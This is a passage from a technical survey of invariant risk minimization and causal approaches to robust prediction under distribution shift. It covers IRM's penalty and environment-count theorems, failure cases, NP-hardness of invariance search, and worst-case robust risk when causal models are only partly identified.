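Only the regression on $X_1$ is the same in both environments. Invariant causal prediction would reject even that one, because it also requires the residuals to have the same distribution in both environments, and the noise in $Y$ differs. Minimizing the higher of the two risks would not find it either. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the two risks, and minimizing any such average gives $X_2$ a large coefficient.

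### The gradient penalty

Solving an inner problem for every candidate representation is expensive, so the practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraints with a penalty. The representation now outputs the prediction itself, and the classifier is just multiplication by $w = 1$. If multiplying all the predictions by a slightly different number would lower the risk in some environment, the predictor is not optimal there. The derivative of the risk at $w = 1$ detects this:

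$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w\,\Phi) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right].$$

The user chooses $\lambda$, which sets the weight of invariance against accuracy.

In the example, let the prediction be $aX_1 + bX_2$. Under squared error, the derivative is zero exactly when

$$\sigma^2\,(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b) + b^2 = 0.$$

For a single value of $\sigma^2$ the solutions form an ellipse, and most of them put weight on $X_2$. If the equation has to hold for both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$, the bracket and $b^2$ must each be zero, so $b = 0$ and $a$ is either 0 or 1. The solution $a = 0$ ignores the input and has risk $2\sigma^2$, while $a = 1$ is the causal predictor and has risk $\sigma^2$, so the risk term favours the causal predictor. But the two solutions are separate minima of the penalty, and training may reach either one, depending on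 where it starts.

### The linear theorem

Two environments are enough for two features here. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a more general result for linear models. They assume that $Y = \gamma \cdot Z_1 + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$. The learner observes $Z_1$ only as part of $X$, a $d$-dimensional linear mixture of $Z_1$ and other variables $Z_2$. These other variables may be correlated with $Z_1$ and the noise in any way. They also assume that some linear map recovers $Z_1$ from $X$.

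Let $\Phi$ be a linear representation of rank $r$, meaning that it keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs. If the learner has more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments and they differ enough from one another, any predictor on top of $\Phi$ that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments. "Enough" has a precise meaning, linear general position, under which each new environment adds a constraint that the others do not already imply. Only exceptional collections of environments violate it. With ten observed dimensions, a representation of rank five needs eight environments and one of rank one needs twenty.

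The theorem requires neither a causal graph nor Gaussian data, and the environments can come from any type of intervention. But it does not extend to neural networks. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to formulate a nonlinear version of general position and could not. They argue that the theorem overstates how many environments are needed. It requires more than twelve for a representation of rank ten, but in simulations with ten causes and ten effects of the target, IRM needed only three to recover the coefficients more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction.

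### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work out how many environments IRM needs in a simple classification model. The label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$, and two groups of features depend on it:

$$z_c \sim N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

$\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the same in every environment, so the features $z_c$ are invariant. $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ vary across environments, so the $d_e$ features in $z_e$ have a spurious association with the label. The learner has unlimited data from $E$ training environments and observes $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, where $f$ loses no information. The target is the optimal invariant predictor, which is the best classifier that uses $z_c$ alone.

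Suppose $f$ and the representation are linear. If $E > d_e$, then except in degenerate cases, every representation that satisfies IRM's constraints with a nonzero classifier ignores the spurious features $z_e$. If $E \le d_e$ and the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraints, uses $z_e$, and has a lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor, so a learner that solves the IRM problem perfectly will choose the wrong predictor.

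The proof uses a combination of spurious features that happens to behave identically in all the training environments. For a combination $p \cdot z_e$ with $p$ of length one, the best coefficient is $2\,p\cdot\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$. Requiring this coefficient to be the same in every environment imposes $E$ linear conditions on the $d_e$ entries of $p$, which can all be met when $E \le d_e$.

For example, suppose both classes are equally common, every feature has variance 1, the single invariant feature has mean $y$, and there are two spurious features.

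| Environment | Means of the spurious features | Sign of their sum is right | Sign of the invariant feature is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | $2y$ and $0$ | 92% | 84% |
| Training 2 | $0$ and $2y$ | 92% | 84% |
| Test | $-2y$ and $0$ | 8% | 84% |

Neither spurious feature is stable by itself, but their sum has mean $2y$ and variance 2 in both training environments. The sum therefore passes IRM's test, and it predicts $y$ more accurately than the invariant feature does. It would fail the test if there were a third training environment in which both spurious features had mean $2y$, because its mean would double to $4y$.

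The predictor in this example uses only spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such predictors exist whenever $E \le d_e$, and that they outperform the optimal invariant predictor in every training environment where the spurious combination is informative enough. In their numerical examples, this continued until the number of environments reached roughly the number of spurious features minus the number of invariant ones. They expect $d_e$ to be far larger than $E$ for complex data such as images.

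Their threshold is somewhat lower than the original theorem's. With five invariant and five spurious dimensions, it is six environments instead of eight. They also point out a gap in the original argument. The number of environments it requires depends on the rank of $\Phi$, but nothing in IRM's objective controls that rank.

### The nonlinear case

If the representation can be nonlinear, more environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor by drawing a ball around the centre of each cluster of spurious features in the training data, large enough to contain almost all of the cluster. Inside the balls, the representation outputs only the invariant features. Outside them, it outputs all the features, and the classifier uses these as an ERM classifier would.

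On the training data, this predictor is nearly indistinguishable from the optimal invariant predictor. When $\sigma_e = 1$, the two differ on at most a fraction

$$p = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{8}\, d_e \min\{\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2\}\right)$$

of the training distribution, where $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the balls. With 100 spurious features and $\epsilon = 2$, that is about four cases in a million. IRM's penalty is on the order of $p^2$, so it barely registers the difference. In a test environment whose spurious features are centred far enough from all the training clusters, almost every input falls outside the balls, and the predictor does what ERM would do. If the spurious associations also reverse strongly enough, it errs on more than 97% of cases.

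The theorem proves that some bad solution scores almost perfectly on IRM's objective, but not that training a neural network would find it. It still rules out any guarantee based only on low training risk and a low penalty. Such a guarantee would be possible if the training environments covered the whole range of spurious features, but Rosenfeld and colleagues observe that ERM should also do well in that case. Their results extend to several variants of IRM, including one that penalizes differences in risk between environments.

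### When IRM has an advantage over ERM

The linear theorems assume unlimited data. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) calculates how many examples each method needs and finds that the number depends on the kind of shift.

Under covariate shift, IRM offers no advantage over ERM. Both converge to the same predictor, and a learner with a large class of candidate models needs almost the same number of examples for each. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, there are a million candidates, and the learner wants to come within 0.1 of the lowest risk with 95% probability. The bound is about 14,000 examples for ERM and about 14,600 for IRM, as long as the tolerance on IRM's penalty is not too strict.

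If the features include effects of the target, or if a confounder links the features to the target, ERM converges to a predictor that uses the spurious features, and more data do not correct this. In linear and polynomial models, IRM comes within about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the right coefficients with on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ examples, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance on the penalty. But this result also requires many environments. Their number must grow like $n^p$ for a polynomial of degree $p$ in $n$ inputs, which is on the order of 100 for a quadratic in ten inputs.

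Ahuja and colleagues tested these predictions on variants of Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that Arjovsky and colleagues designed for IRM. The label records whether the digit is five or higher, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. In this version, the label affects the colour. IRM had lower test error than ERM in this version, in one where a confounder links colour and label, and in a mixture of the two. In a fourth version with pure covariate shift, neither method was consistently better. In the confounded version, ERM's error was 0.7 and IRM's was 0.45, only slightly below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

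### Data without environment labels

Many datasets pool examples from different sources without recording where each one came from. Several methods try to infer the environments and then look for invariance across them. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is impossible without further assumptions. Its example compares two ways of generating a binary label $Y$ and two binary features.

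In process A, $X_1$ is a fair coin toss, $Y$ copies $X_1$ with probability 0.75, and $X_2$ copies $Y$ with a probability that depends on the environment. In process B, $X_2$ is the fair coin toss, $Y$ copies $X_2$ with probability 0.85, and $X_1$ copies $Y$ with a probability that depends on the environment. Each process has two environments of equal size.

| | $X_1$ matches $Y$ | $X_2$ matches $Y$ |
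|---|---|---|
| Process A, environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Process A, environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Process A, pooled | 75% | 85% |
| Process B, environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Process B, environment 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Process B, pooled | 75% | 85% |

The invariant feature is $X_1$ in process A and $X_2$ in process B, but the two processes have the same joint distribution once the environments are pooled. In both, the two features match the label in 63.75% of cases, only $X_1$ does in 11.25%, only $X_2$ does in 21.25%, and neither does in 3.75%. Any algorithm given only the pooled data must treat the two processes identically, so it will fail on at least one of them. With environment labels, the table shows which feature is invariant. Lin and colleagues prove that for any distribution of inputs and labels that contains spurious features, some other process produces the same distribution with different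 invariant features.

Process A is Colored MNIST, with shape as $X_1$ and colour as $X_2$. Lin and colleagues built a counterpart from process B, in which colour is the invariant feature, and tested EIIL, a method that infers environments using an ordinarily trained model. EIIL's test accuracy was 67% on the original and 18% on the counterpart. IRM, which was given the true environment labels, scored 66% and 85%. EIIL's success on the original therefore depended on a built-in bias that happened to suit that dataset.

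Extra information about each example can take the place of environment labels. Lin and colleagues use an auxiliary variable $Z$, such as the time or place at which someone took a photograph. Their method, ZIN, learns how to divide the data into environments as a function of $Z$. It searches for the division that makes the invariance penalty as large as possible, while the predictor tries to keep the total of risk and penalty small. Two conditions on $Z$ matter:

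- Once the invariant features are known, $Z$ carries no further information about the target.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on $Z$ changes that feature's relation to the target.

Together with some technical assumptions, these conditions ensure that ZIN selects exactly the invariant features. ZIN needs both conditions, because it discards invariant features if the first fails and keeps spurious ones if the second fails. The first condition rules out any $Z$ that is a direct cause or effect of the target. It also rules out divisions that can depend freely on the label or on the identity of each example, as EIIL's can.

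Two experiments show how the choice of $Z$ affects ZIN's accuracy. In the first, models learned to classify land cover from satellite data outside Africa and were tested on data from Africa. ZIN's accuracy was 66.1% with location as $Z$ but 62.5% with climate, which Lin and colleagues attribute to climate itself helping to predict land cover. In the second, models learned to detect smiles in photographs of celebrities, where smiling had a spurious association with gender. ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% when $Z$ was a single attribute, about the same as for ERM, and rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven. Judging whether a given $Z$ meets the conditions still requires knowledge of the field. The theorem covers feature selection and linear representations but not neural networks in general.

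### The cost of searching for invariance

Even with environment labels and unlimited data, finding an invariant predictor may take too long. An exhaustive search over $d$ features has to check $2^d$ subsets, and Gu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time in every case unless P = NP.

Gu and colleagues study a deliberately simple version of the problem, in which the learner knows the exact covariances among the features and between each feature and the target in two environments. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any nonempty subset of features has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both environments. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. A quick algorithm for any NP-hard problem would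 give a quick algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a quick algorithm, but this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, is unproved.

The proof translates a known NP-hard problem, 3-SAT, into a search for invariance. A 3-SAT problem is a list of $k$ clauses such as "$A$ or $B$ or not $C$", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. If a clause contains three different variables, seven of the eight ways to set them satisfy it. Gu and colleagues create seven features per clause, one for each of these ways, and then add one final feature, so $d = 7k + 1$.

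In the first environment, the features are uncorrelated, each has variance 1, and each has covariance 1 with the target. Regression on any subset therefore gives every chosen feature a coefficient of exactly 1. A subset is invariant only if coefficients of 1 also solve the regression in the second environment, where the covariances are as follows:

- Every feature has variance $5d$.
- Two clause features have covariance 1 if they contradict each other and 0 otherwise. Two features for the same clause always count as contradictory.
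- The final feature has covariance $\tfrac12$ with every clause feature.
- The covariance with the target is $5d + \tfrac12$ for a clause feature and $5d + \tfrac{k}{2}$ for the final feature.

For coefficients of 1 to be correct, each chosen feature's variance plus its covariances with the other chosen features must equal its covariance with the target. For a clause feature, this means

$$5d + (\text{number of contradictions}) + \tfrac12\,[\text{if the final feature is chosen}] = 5d + \tfrac12.$$

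The number of contradictions is a whole number, so it must be zero and the subset must include the final feature. For the final feature, the requirement is $5d + \tfrac{m}{2} = 5d + \tfrac{k}{2}$, where $m$ is the number of clause features in the subset. So $m = k$, and because features for the same clause contradict each other, the subset contains exactly one per clause. These features describe an assignment that satisfies every clause. The invariant subsets therefore correspond one to one to the solutions of the 3-SAT problem, so a fast algorithm for detecting invariance would also solve 3-SAT fast.

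The difficulty persists even if there is at most one nontrivial invariant subset and the data identify it, so having too many invariant subsets to choose from is not the cause. The proof for this case, however, uses a randomized translation.

Finding an approximate solution is also hard. In these constructed examples the right coefficients are all 0 or 1, so an algorithm that came close enough could round its answer to get the exact one. Gu and colleagues show that a relative squared error below $1/(20d)$ is close enough, and a more elaborate construction raises this threshold to $d^{-\epsilon}$ for any fixed $\epsilon > 0$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 1,000 features, the threshold is about 0.5, which is very lenient. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below this threshold on every problem, however many examples it has. Selecting a small set of useful features for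 ordinary prediction can also be NP-hard, but fast algorithms still achieve a reasonable error on that problem. The obstacle to finding invariant features is computation rather than data, because an exhaustive search needs about as many examples as ordinary regression.

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm if P ≠ NP, but proving that the search takes exponential time would require a stronger assumption. The theorem leaves open whether exact search is feasible for problems of moderate size. An algorithm that took $2^{\sqrt d}$ steps for $d$ features would not be polynomial, yet with 400 features it would need about a million steps, compared with $2^{400}$ for checking every subset. Gu and colleagues do not offer such an algorithm, but their proof does not rule one out. Using a fast 3-SAT algorithm would require translating the invariance problem into 3-SAT, and the resulting formula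 could be so much larger than the original problem that the saving disappears.

### A relaxed search

The hardness result concerns the worst case, and real problems may have structure that makes them easier. Gu and colleagues propose an estimator that exploits this. It minimizes the pooled squared error plus a penalty on each coefficient:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e} E\big[(Y^{(e)} - \beta^\top X^{(e)})^2\big] + \gamma \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_k(j)\,|\beta_j|.$$

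The weight $w_k(j)$ measures how much predictions that use feature $j$ vary between environments. The parameter $k$ limits the computation. With $k = 1$, which requires the least computation, the learner regresses the target on each feature separately and compares the slopes.

If the causes are uncorrelated, each has the same slope in every environment, so its weight is zero and it incurs no penalty. Given enough variation between environments, every spurious feature has a positive weight, and a large enough $\gamma$ removes them all. If the causes are correlated, the learner may need a larger $k$. At the maximum $k$, the estimator finds the right answer under the same conditions as an exhaustive search, but it no longer saves computation.

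Smaller values of $\gamma$ give compromises between pooled regression and the causal predictor, as in anchor regression. Gu and colleagues prove that, for $k = 1$, each compromise is optimal in the worst case over a robustness set in which the covariance between feature $j$ and the target can change by up to $\gamma\, w_1(j)$. The set therefore allows large changes in relations that varied during training and none in those that stayed fixed.

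In the three-variable example, $X_1$ has weight zero. The slope of $X_2$ changes only from 0.952 to 0.976, so its weight after scaling is 0.06. In the version of the objective used in the proof, which has half the squared error, $\gamma$ has to reach about 44 before $X_2$ drops out. A spurious feature is therefore hard to remove when it is highly informative and its slope has barely varied in training.

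### When three environments are enough

Two theorems from 2026 need far fewer environments than the linear theory of IRM, but they make other strong assumptions. *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proves that three environments, one base and two auxiliary, can identify the entire causal graph, regardless of the number of variables or the form of the nonlinear relations.

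The proof assumes that every causal mechanism stays fixed and that only the distributions of the noise terms change. Consider two variables, where $X_1$ causes $X_2$ and $s_2$ is the noise in $X_2$. Let $p^0$, $p^1$ and $p^2$ be the densities in the three environments. The difference between the log densities of two environments does not depend on the volume term that the mechanisms contribute, because that term is the same in both. The derivative of this difference with respect to $X_2$ still contains a factor that depends on the mechanism, but dividing the derivative for one auxiliary environment by the derivative for the other cancels it:

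$$R_2 = \frac{\dfrac{d}{ds_2}\big[\log p^0(s_2) - \log p^1(s_2)\big]}{\dfrac{d}{ds_2}\big[\log p^0(s_2) - \log p^2(s_2)\big]}.$$

This ratio depends only on $s_2$, so it is independent of $X_1$. The corresponding ratio for $X_1$ depends on the noise in both variables and is not independent of $X_2$. An independence test therefore shows which variable is the effect. In a larger graph, the method finds a variable with no effects, removes it, and repeats.

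This does not contradict the lower bound of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because in their model the relation between the label and the spurious features changes between environments, whereas here all such relations are fixed. Montagna and Locatello also assume that the data contain the causal variables themselves rather than pixels, and that there are no hidden confounders or feedback loops. They further assume that the noise terms can be recovered exactly from the observed variables, and that the noise in every variable shifts, including the target's. But the causal theorem of the previous section applies only if the target's noise stays unchanged in test environments. So the environments useful for finding the graph may lie outside the robustness set for which the graph gives a guarantee.

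Montagna and Locatello tested their algorithm only on simulated data, with 3,000 observations per environment. They measured error as the share of true causal arrows that the estimated ordering of the variables ruled out. The error was about 0.1 for graphs of three variables and 0.3 for graphs of twenty. Established methods that use a single environment did no better than a random ordering. They present the algorithm as a check on the theory, not as a practical tool.

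Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, address a smaller problem: which kind of invariance to impose. They consider three candidate causal structures, each with its own condition on the representation, where $E$ is the environment:

| Structure | Condition |
|---|---|
| The target causes the features | $\Phi(X)$ is independent of $E$ given $Y$ |
| Features cause the target, with confounding among the features | $Y$ is independent of $E$ given $\Phi(X)$ |
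| Features cause the target, with a confounder that also affects the target | $\Phi(X)$ is independent of $E$ |

IRM always imposes a version of the second condition, which may force the representation to discard useful information if the true structure is a different one. Behnam and Wang's method measures how badly a representation violates each condition and concentrates the penalty on the condition it violates least. They prove that the method selects the right structure with high probability if one of the three structures is correct and if the distributions of the features, of the features given the target, and of the target given the features all vary across environments.

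The sample size in the theorem depends on $\eta$, the gap between the violations of the right and wrong conditions. With a standard kernel and $\eta = 0.1$, the main term of the bound comes to about 3.9 million examples for 95% confidence. The method did much better in practice than the bound suggests. On simulated data, it chose correctly in at least 95% of runs with 5,000 examples, and in 75% to 95% of runs on five benchmarks based on published causal networks.

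The choice among the three structures is not always meaningful. In Colored MNIST, the mix of digit shapes and the relation between shape and label are the same in all environments, so a representation of shape alone meets all three conditions. The method still selected the first structure in 92% of runs. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, statistical tests rejected all three conditions whichever style Behnam and Wang held out. They therefore describe the selected structure as the closest of the three, and the theorem's assumption that one of the structures is correct does not hold on PACS.

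## What can be guaranteed when causal knowledge is incomplete?

Several causal models often fit the data from the observed environments equally well. These models can still imply different effects of a new shift, and therefore different values for a predictor's robust risk. The robust risk is then only partially identifiable, meaning that the data narrow it to a set of possible values but not to a single value.

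Suppose a learner predicts $Y$ from two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and has data from two environments, an unshifted one and one in which only $X_1$ shifts. If the averages of $X_1$ and $Y$ both rise by 2, the causal coefficient of $X_1$ is 1. The data allow no such comparison for $X_2$. In the training data, $Y$ rises by 0.5 for each unit of $X_2$, but a hidden confounder could cause some or all of that slope. The table lists three models that fit equally well. Its last column shows what happens when $X_2$ shifts by 2 in a new environment and the predictor gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.5.

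| Causal coefficient of $X_2$ | Slope due to confounding | Slope in training data | Resulting change in $Y$ | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 9 |

Kostin and colleagues propose to prepare for the worst model as well as the worst shift. Let $\Theta_{\text{eq}}$ be the set of all models that reproduce the training distributions, and let $R_{\text{rob}}(f;\theta)$ be the robust risk that $f$ would have if model $\theta$ were true. The worst-case robust risk is

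$$\mathfrak{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) = \sup_{\theta \in \Theta_{\text{eq}}} R_{\text{rob}}(f;\theta).$$

The learner can work out the worst-case risk over the models in the set from the training distributions, even when the models imply different robust risks. When they all imply the same one, the worst-case risk equals the robust risk from the first section. No algorithm can guarantee a risk below the lowest worst-case risk that any predictor reaches, and collecting more data from the same environments does not lower this limit.

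### The linear case

Kostin and colleagues calculate this limit for a linear model. In environment $e$,

$$X_e = A_e + \eta, \qquad Y_e = \beta^{*\top} X_e + \xi.$$

$A_e$ is the shift in environment $e$. The causal coefficients $\beta^*$ and the joint distribution of the noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ are the same in every environment. The noise terms may be correlated, which allows for hidden confounding. The reference training environment, indexed 0, has no shift.

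The reference environment makes it possible to separate causal effects from confounding. Confounding adds the same amount to the average product of features and target in every environment, so it cancels in the difference:

$$E[X_e Y_e] - E[X_0 Y_0] = E[A_e A_e^\top]\,\beta^*.$$

The learner can estimate the left side directly and $E[A_e A_e^\top]$ from the change in the features alone. These equations determine $\beta^*$ along every direction in which some training environment shifted, but not its component orthogonal to those directions.

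Without a further assumption, the unknown component could be arbitrarily large and the worst-case robust risk infinite. So the analyst has to assume that the whole vector $\beta^*$ has length at most some number $B$. If $\beta^S$ is the known component, then by Pythagoras the unknown component has length at most $C = \sqrt{B^2 - \lVert\beta^S\rVert^2}$. For example, if $B = 5$ and the known component has length 3, then $C = 4$.

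Test shifts can have two parts. One lies in directions seen during training, where a matrix $M_{\text{seen}}$ describes its shape and $\gamma$ its strength. The other lies in unseen directions, which the columns of a matrix $R$ span, and its mean square in any of these directions is at most $\gamma'$. For a predictor with weights $\beta$, the worst-case robust risk is

$$R_0(\beta) + \gamma\,(\beta^S - \beta)^\top M_{\text{seen}}\,(\beta^S - \beta) + \gamma'\big(C + \lVert R^\top \beta\rVert\big)^2.$$

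The first term is the ordinary risk in the reference environment. The second penalizes weights that differ from the causal coefficients in the seen directions. In the third, $\lVert R^\top\beta\rVert$ is the total weight on the unseen directions. The worst model that fits the data has an unknown component of length $C$ pointing opposite to those weights. The gap between prediction and truth therefore grows by $C + \lVert R^\top\beta\rVert$ for each unit of shift. In the table above, that model has coefficient −1, and the gap is 1.5.

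If there are no unseen shifts, the best achievable risk levels off as seen shifts grow, because a learner can match $\beta^S$ in the seen directions, which makes the second term zero however large $\gamma$ is. This is why anchor regression can have a guarantee even when the data don't identify all the causal coefficients. When there are unseen shifts, the third term is at least $\gamma' C^2$ for every predictor, so the best achievable risk rises linearly with the strength of those shifts.

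In the two-feature example, let $C = 1$. Suppose the ordinary risk is 1 if the predictor ignores $X_2$ and 0.7 if it gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.5, the best weight when nothing shifts. The third term is $\gamma'$ for a weight of 0 and $2.25\gamma'$ for a weight of 0.5. Moving from 0 to 0.5 therefore lowers the ordinary risk by 0.3 but raises the third term by $1.25\gamma'$, so a weight of 0.5 is worse than 0 once $\gamma'$ exceeds 0.24. Weights between 0 and 0.5 can do better than either.

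| Strength of unseen shift, $\gamma'$ | Risk with weight 0.5 | Risk with weight 0 | Best weight | Risk with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 1.10 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| 0.24 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| 0.6 | 2.05 | 1.60 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 5.20 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |

The best weight shrinks as $\gamma'$ grows and reaches zero at 0.6. Kostin and colleagues prove that, in general, the best predictor puts no weight on the unseen directions once $\gamma'$ passes some threshold. They call this abstaining.

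If the noise in $X_1$ is uncorrelated with the noise in $X_2$, anchor regression and ordinary regression both give $X_2$ a weight of 0.5 in this example. Increasing the robustness parameter of anchor regression doesn't change this weight, because the penalty only concerns shifts that occurred in training. The second column of the table therefore applies to both methods. In simulations with 15 features and six shifted training environments, Kostin and colleagues added test shifts in two new directions. The errors of anchor regression and ordinary regression rose much more steeply than the error of the worst-case robust predictor, which stayed close to the theoretical limit. However, that predictor had the advantage of being given the true value of $\gamma'$.

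### A test on gene expression

Kostin and colleagues also tested their predictor on measurements of gene activity in single human cells, in some of which biologists had silenced one gene. Each of 28 genes that are always active in untreated cells was the target of a separate prediction problem. The features were the three genes that best predicted the target.

Each training set combined 10,691 untreated cells with 20 cells in which one of the three feature genes had been silenced, so it contained one direction of shift. In the test sets, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells had an unseen shift, meaning that one of the other two genes had been silenced, and the rest had the same gene silenced as in training. The researchers also varied the strength of the shift by first keeping only the test cells closest to the untreated average and then adding more distant ones.

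When the test set contained only the familiar shift, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest error, as their guarantees would suggest. When some cells had an unseen shift, both methods did worse than ordinary regression. The worst-case robust predictor did better than all three, and its lead over anchor regression and DRIG grew with the share of unseen shifts. As the shift grew stronger, error increased considerably for the older invariance methods (including anchor regression, DRIG and invariant causal prediction) but stayed fairly stable for the worst-case robust predictor.

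This is encouraging because gene regulation does not have to be linear and the researchers used a single default, $C = 1$, for all 28 problems. But the test favoured the method in one respect, because the linear model does not allow interventions on the target gene and no test set contained cells in which that gene had been silenced.

### Shifts in the target itself

The model of Kostin and colleagues also excludes interventions on hidden confounders. The calculation that separates causal effects from confounding depends on both exclusions. Suppose a training environment shifts a single feature by 2 and also adds 1 to the equation for $Y$. The difference in average products is then $4\beta^* + 2$. Dividing by 4, the squared shift, gives $\beta^* + 0.5$. The learner would treat this wrong coefficient as known and use it in the formula for the worst-case robust risk.

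Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, avoid the problem by giving up the causal model. They need only two training environments in which the features and target have finite variances. Let $G$ be the difference between the environments in the average products of the features, and let $Z$ be the difference in the average products of features and target. The method solves $G\tilde\beta = Z$, so $\tilde\beta$ describes how the target moved with the features from one environment to the other. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the risks in the two environments, the worst-case risk of a linear predictor is exactly

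$$\tfrac12\big(R_1(\beta) + R_2(\beta)\big) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,(\beta - \tilde\beta)^\top |G|\,(\beta - \tilde\beta),$$

where $|G|$ is $G$ with its negative eigenvalues made positive. With $\gamma = 0$, minimizing this expression gives ordinary regression on the pooled data, and as $\gamma$ grows, the solution approaches $\tilde\beta$.

The formula holds even if the two environments have different causal graphs. Berarducci and colleagues give an example in which $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$ in one environment and a cause of $Y$ in the other. The assumptions are instead in the definition of the robustness set, which contains the distributions whose average products stay below a limit computed from the training data. In every environment in this set, the risk of $\tilde\beta$ is therefore no higher than its average risk in training. The guarantee covers new environments only if the target keeps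 changing with the features in roughly the proportions that $\tilde\beta$ describes. The set allows no additional shift in directions where the two training environments did not differ.

The robust predictor can be far from the causal one, as another of their examples shows. $X_1$ causes $Y$ with a coefficient of 1, $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, and the second environment shifts all three. The causal weights are 1 and 0, but the method's limit is about 0.44 and −0.92. $X_2$ gets a large weight because, unlike $X_1$, it carries information about the shift in $Y$. That helps as long as future shifts resemble the one in training. If only $X_2$ shifted, say by 3, the squared error of these weights would rise by about 7.6, while the causal predictor's would not change. Berarducci and colleagues prove that their limit equals the causal coefficients if the average of $Y$ given its causes is also linear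 and never changes, and the average product of each feature with the causal predictor's error is the same in every environment.

*Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (2025) extends the guarantees to nonlinear predictors that are linear in a set of learned features. The guarantees still cover only shifts bounded by a weighted combination of the shifts in the training environments.

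### Assumptions in place of environments

Data from a single training environment contains no shifts in any direction. Yang and colleagues show that an assumption about noise can make up for this. They assume that $Y \leftarrow g_0(X) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent of $g_0(X)$. The causal predictor $g_0$ then has the same average squared error whatever value it predicts. This is often not true of predictors that use effects of the target, so Yang and colleagues add a penalty for variation in squared error across predicted values.

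In a simulation with one cause and one effect of the target, a model trained the ordinary way had an error of 2.86 under training conditions, but between 8.93 and 13.86 when the effect's dependence on the target changed. With a strong penalty, the error was between 4.01 and 4.03 in all conditions, about the same as for the causal predictor.

If all the variables are jointly Gaussian, the method cannot distinguish ordinary least squares from the causal predictor, because the errors of least squares are then also independent of its predictions. Even when the variables are not jointly Gaussian, several predictors may pass the test, and Yang and colleagues need an additional condition to identify the causal one. In a harder simulation with a neural network, the penalty reduced the error under the largest shift from 5.0 to 2.3 at best, compared with about 1 for the causal predictor.

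If the learner has several environments, it can add the penalty to DRIG to also protect against changes in the mix of inputs. On gene-silencing data from another human cell line, this combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings.

A Bayesian approach treats identifiability as a matter of degree. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, use a model that, for one feature with mean $\mu$, is

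$$Y = \beta X + K(X - \mu) + \text{noise}.$$

$\beta$ is the causal coefficient, $K$ is the contribution of confounding, and $\mu$ is the average of $X$. The slope of $Y$ on $X$ gives only the sum $\beta + K$, but the average of $Y$ is $\beta\mu$. If $\mu = 2$ and $Y$ averages 2, then $\beta = 1$, and a slope of 0.4 implies $K = -0.6$. In a new environment, the learner can replace $\mu$ with the average of the new inputs, which requires no labels.

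As $\mu$ approaches zero, so does the average of $Y$, whatever the value of $\beta$, and ordinary estimates become unstable. The Bayesian estimates remain stable because they rely more on the prior, the distribution that the analyst assigned to $\beta$ and $K$ before seeing the data. In simulations, the resulting prediction intervals contained the true outcome about as often as they should. But the intervals are not worst-case bounds. When the data contain little information about $\beta$, the intervals mostly reflect the prior, and García Meixide and Ríos Insua chose most of their priors for technical convenience.

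### Bounds from a selection diagram

Sometimes an analyst knows which mechanisms may change but not what they will change to. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) combines this knowledge with data from several source environments to bound a predictor's risk in a target environment with no data. A selection diagram represents this knowledge as a causal graph with square nodes marking the mechanisms that may change. The bound is the highest target risk under any collection of causal models that matches the diagram and the source data. This is the same idea as the worst-case robust risk, but it does not require linear equations or a limit on the size of the shifts.

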